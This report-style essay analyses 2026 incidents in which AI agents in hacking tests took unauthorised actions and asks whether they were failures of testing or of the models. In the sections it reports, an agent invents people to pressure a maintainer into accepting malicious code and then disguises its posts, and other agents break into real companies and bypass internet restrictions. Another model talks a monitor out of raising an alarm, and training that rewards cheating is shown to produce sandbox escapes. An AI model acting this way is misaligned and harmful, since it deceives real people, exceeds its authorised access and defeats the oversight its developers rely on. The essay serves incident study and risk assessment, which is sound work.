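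It based the new view partly on experiments with the Mythos 5 record. When staff edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

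### AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July, security staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. They found, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and the actions occurred in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

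In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also left accounts and instructions online that agents in later runs found and used.

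AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so this was not an escape. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake does not fully explain their behaviour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the episode its clearest example of an agent directing sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour at a real person without being specifically instructed to.

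AISI disclosed the case on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm that same day described more cases involving the two companies' models. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted.

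### How long discovery took

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The table includes this case and lists the longest possible time to discovery where an incident's exact date is not public.

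| Case in 2026 | Intended task | What the agents did | Who discovered it | Time to discovery | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software service, from 26 June | Pass a hacking test | Took administrator control of the service | OpenAI, after the service crashed | 9 days | OpenAI took the service offline |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Pass a hacking test | Broke into live systems and copied private code and data | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI shut down the main model |
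| Claude Opus 4.7 | Retrieve a flag from a made-up company | Took data from a real company of the same name | Anthropic, in a review of old records | Up to nearly 4 months | The runs finished |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Retrieve a flag from a made-up company | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Anthropic, in the same review | Up to nearly 4 months | PyPI removed the software |
| Unreleased Claude model | Retrieve a flag from a made-up company | Broke into a real company's application | Anthropic, in the same review | Up to nearly 4 months | The model stopped |
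| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Retrieve a flag from a made-up company | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About 7 months | The run finished |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Complete a hacking exercise | Tried to deceive real people and plant malicious code | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days | AISI ended all runs within an hour |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Complete a training task | Questioned an outside chatbot | OpenAI | At most 5 days | OpenAI stopped the run |

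People discovered the incidents fastest when someone was watching network traffic or a live system, and slowest when the only evidence was in records nobody had read. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its cases if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

### The pauses that followed

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned training run would stay on hold longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. It also held back many training and testing jobs involving Astra until it could move them to more secure environments, starting with the safety research jobs.

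After the September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause, saying it would suspend training, testing and any tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

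OpenAI later resumed training, and by November Epoch AI was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's existence does not show when training resumed or whether OpenAI lifted every restriction.

Anthropic's first pauses mostly ended within weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by 31 August the company had restarted its hacking tests, both its own and those run by outside partners. It had also resumed most of the riskier reinforcement learning it had paused for several weeks, but some tasks were still awaiting human review or better monitoring. The longer delay to its next model, which Amodei announced in November, was a separate decision.

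Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate its four cases, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended.

### Failures of testing or failures of the models

The incidents can be read as accidents in badly secured tests. The developers had asked the models to hack, switched off the filters that would normally stop them and, in Anthropic's case, told them that nothing they could reach was real. Harmful runs were also rare. Anthropic's first review found six among 141,006. OpenAI found in early experiments that giving its models the instructions and software from one of its products cut their tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99 per cent. A Hugging Face employee who helped analyse the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved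 somewhat cautiously.

Others see these incidents as a sign of much worse to come. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. On this view, the agents' motives matter less than the fact that hundreds of them organised a crime that no person had asked for, without the knowledge of the company that ran them.

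A faulty set-up explains some cases much better than others. It explains a good deal about Opus 4.7, which attacked a company that had the right name and could be reached from the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A faulty set-up explains less about Hugging Face, where the agents had no open way out and broke through the barriers using previously unknown flaws. In AISI's case the way out was left open on purpose, but nobody had asked the agents to invent people and lie to a stranger.

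Anthropic has also tested whether flawed training can cause such behaviour by training a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat at. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding cheating can teach a model to do real harm to complete a task. It doesn't prove that this happened in July, and Anthropic says it found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

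Such flaws are hard to keep out. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them, including some that rewarded cheating and some that could not be completed. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

The lack of safeguards is more reassuring for customers than for anyone worried about an accidental AGI, because developers must test a model without its filters to find out what it can do. A model with unexpected abilities would therefore probably first run in these conditions. Better monitoring should help. OpenAI believes its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But when one of Anthropic's new monitors was tested on the Mythos 5 record, it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated and raised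 no alarm.

### The incidents and the four steps

None of these cases shows an unrecognised AGI. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills because it knew about them, and it had trained the main model to persist and to cooperate. The agents also had obvious weaknesses. They spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist, sometimes came into conflict with each other, and never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

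Nobody had planned the way the Hugging Face agents organised themselves. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This resembles the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which a group can do what no member can. But these agents were mostly copies of one model working on one kind of problem, whereas a patchwork AGI would need a wide range of skills. The incident is evidence that groups of agents can form without a designer, but not that such groups become generally intelligent.

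The incidents are the strongest evidence yet for the second step, in which developers fail to notice in time. OpenAI had several warnings over two months, and individual employees saw the important facts, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not connect those facts. Anthropic had complete records of four break-ins and had not read them. Both companies were looking for dangerous hacking ability, so they would probably have been even slower to notice an ability they were not testing for.

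The third step, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions, clearly happened. Uuk and colleagues could not tell from earlier studies whether models would deceive anyone without strong encouragement. AISI's agent deceived someone without such encouragement while trying to finish an ordinary exercise. The agents also sought access and information as means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts, but they showed little sign of a drive to survive. Some of the Hugging Face agents agreed to experiments that crashed their own runs.

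The fourth step did not happen, partly because people stopped agents once they knew about them. In most of Anthropic's cases, however, nobody intervened, and the attacks ended because the tests did. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face also stopped early on 12 July, when their runs ended all at once for reasons METR's investigators could not establish. Switching off an agent also does not undo what it has done. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material the attackers had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software service.

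OpenAI arguably lost control for several days in July under the European wording, which requires only that people lose the ability to direct a model reliably. The Safety Report's definition does not fit, because there was always a clear way to stop the agents. All these cases are deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, because the damage was limited and people could contain it.
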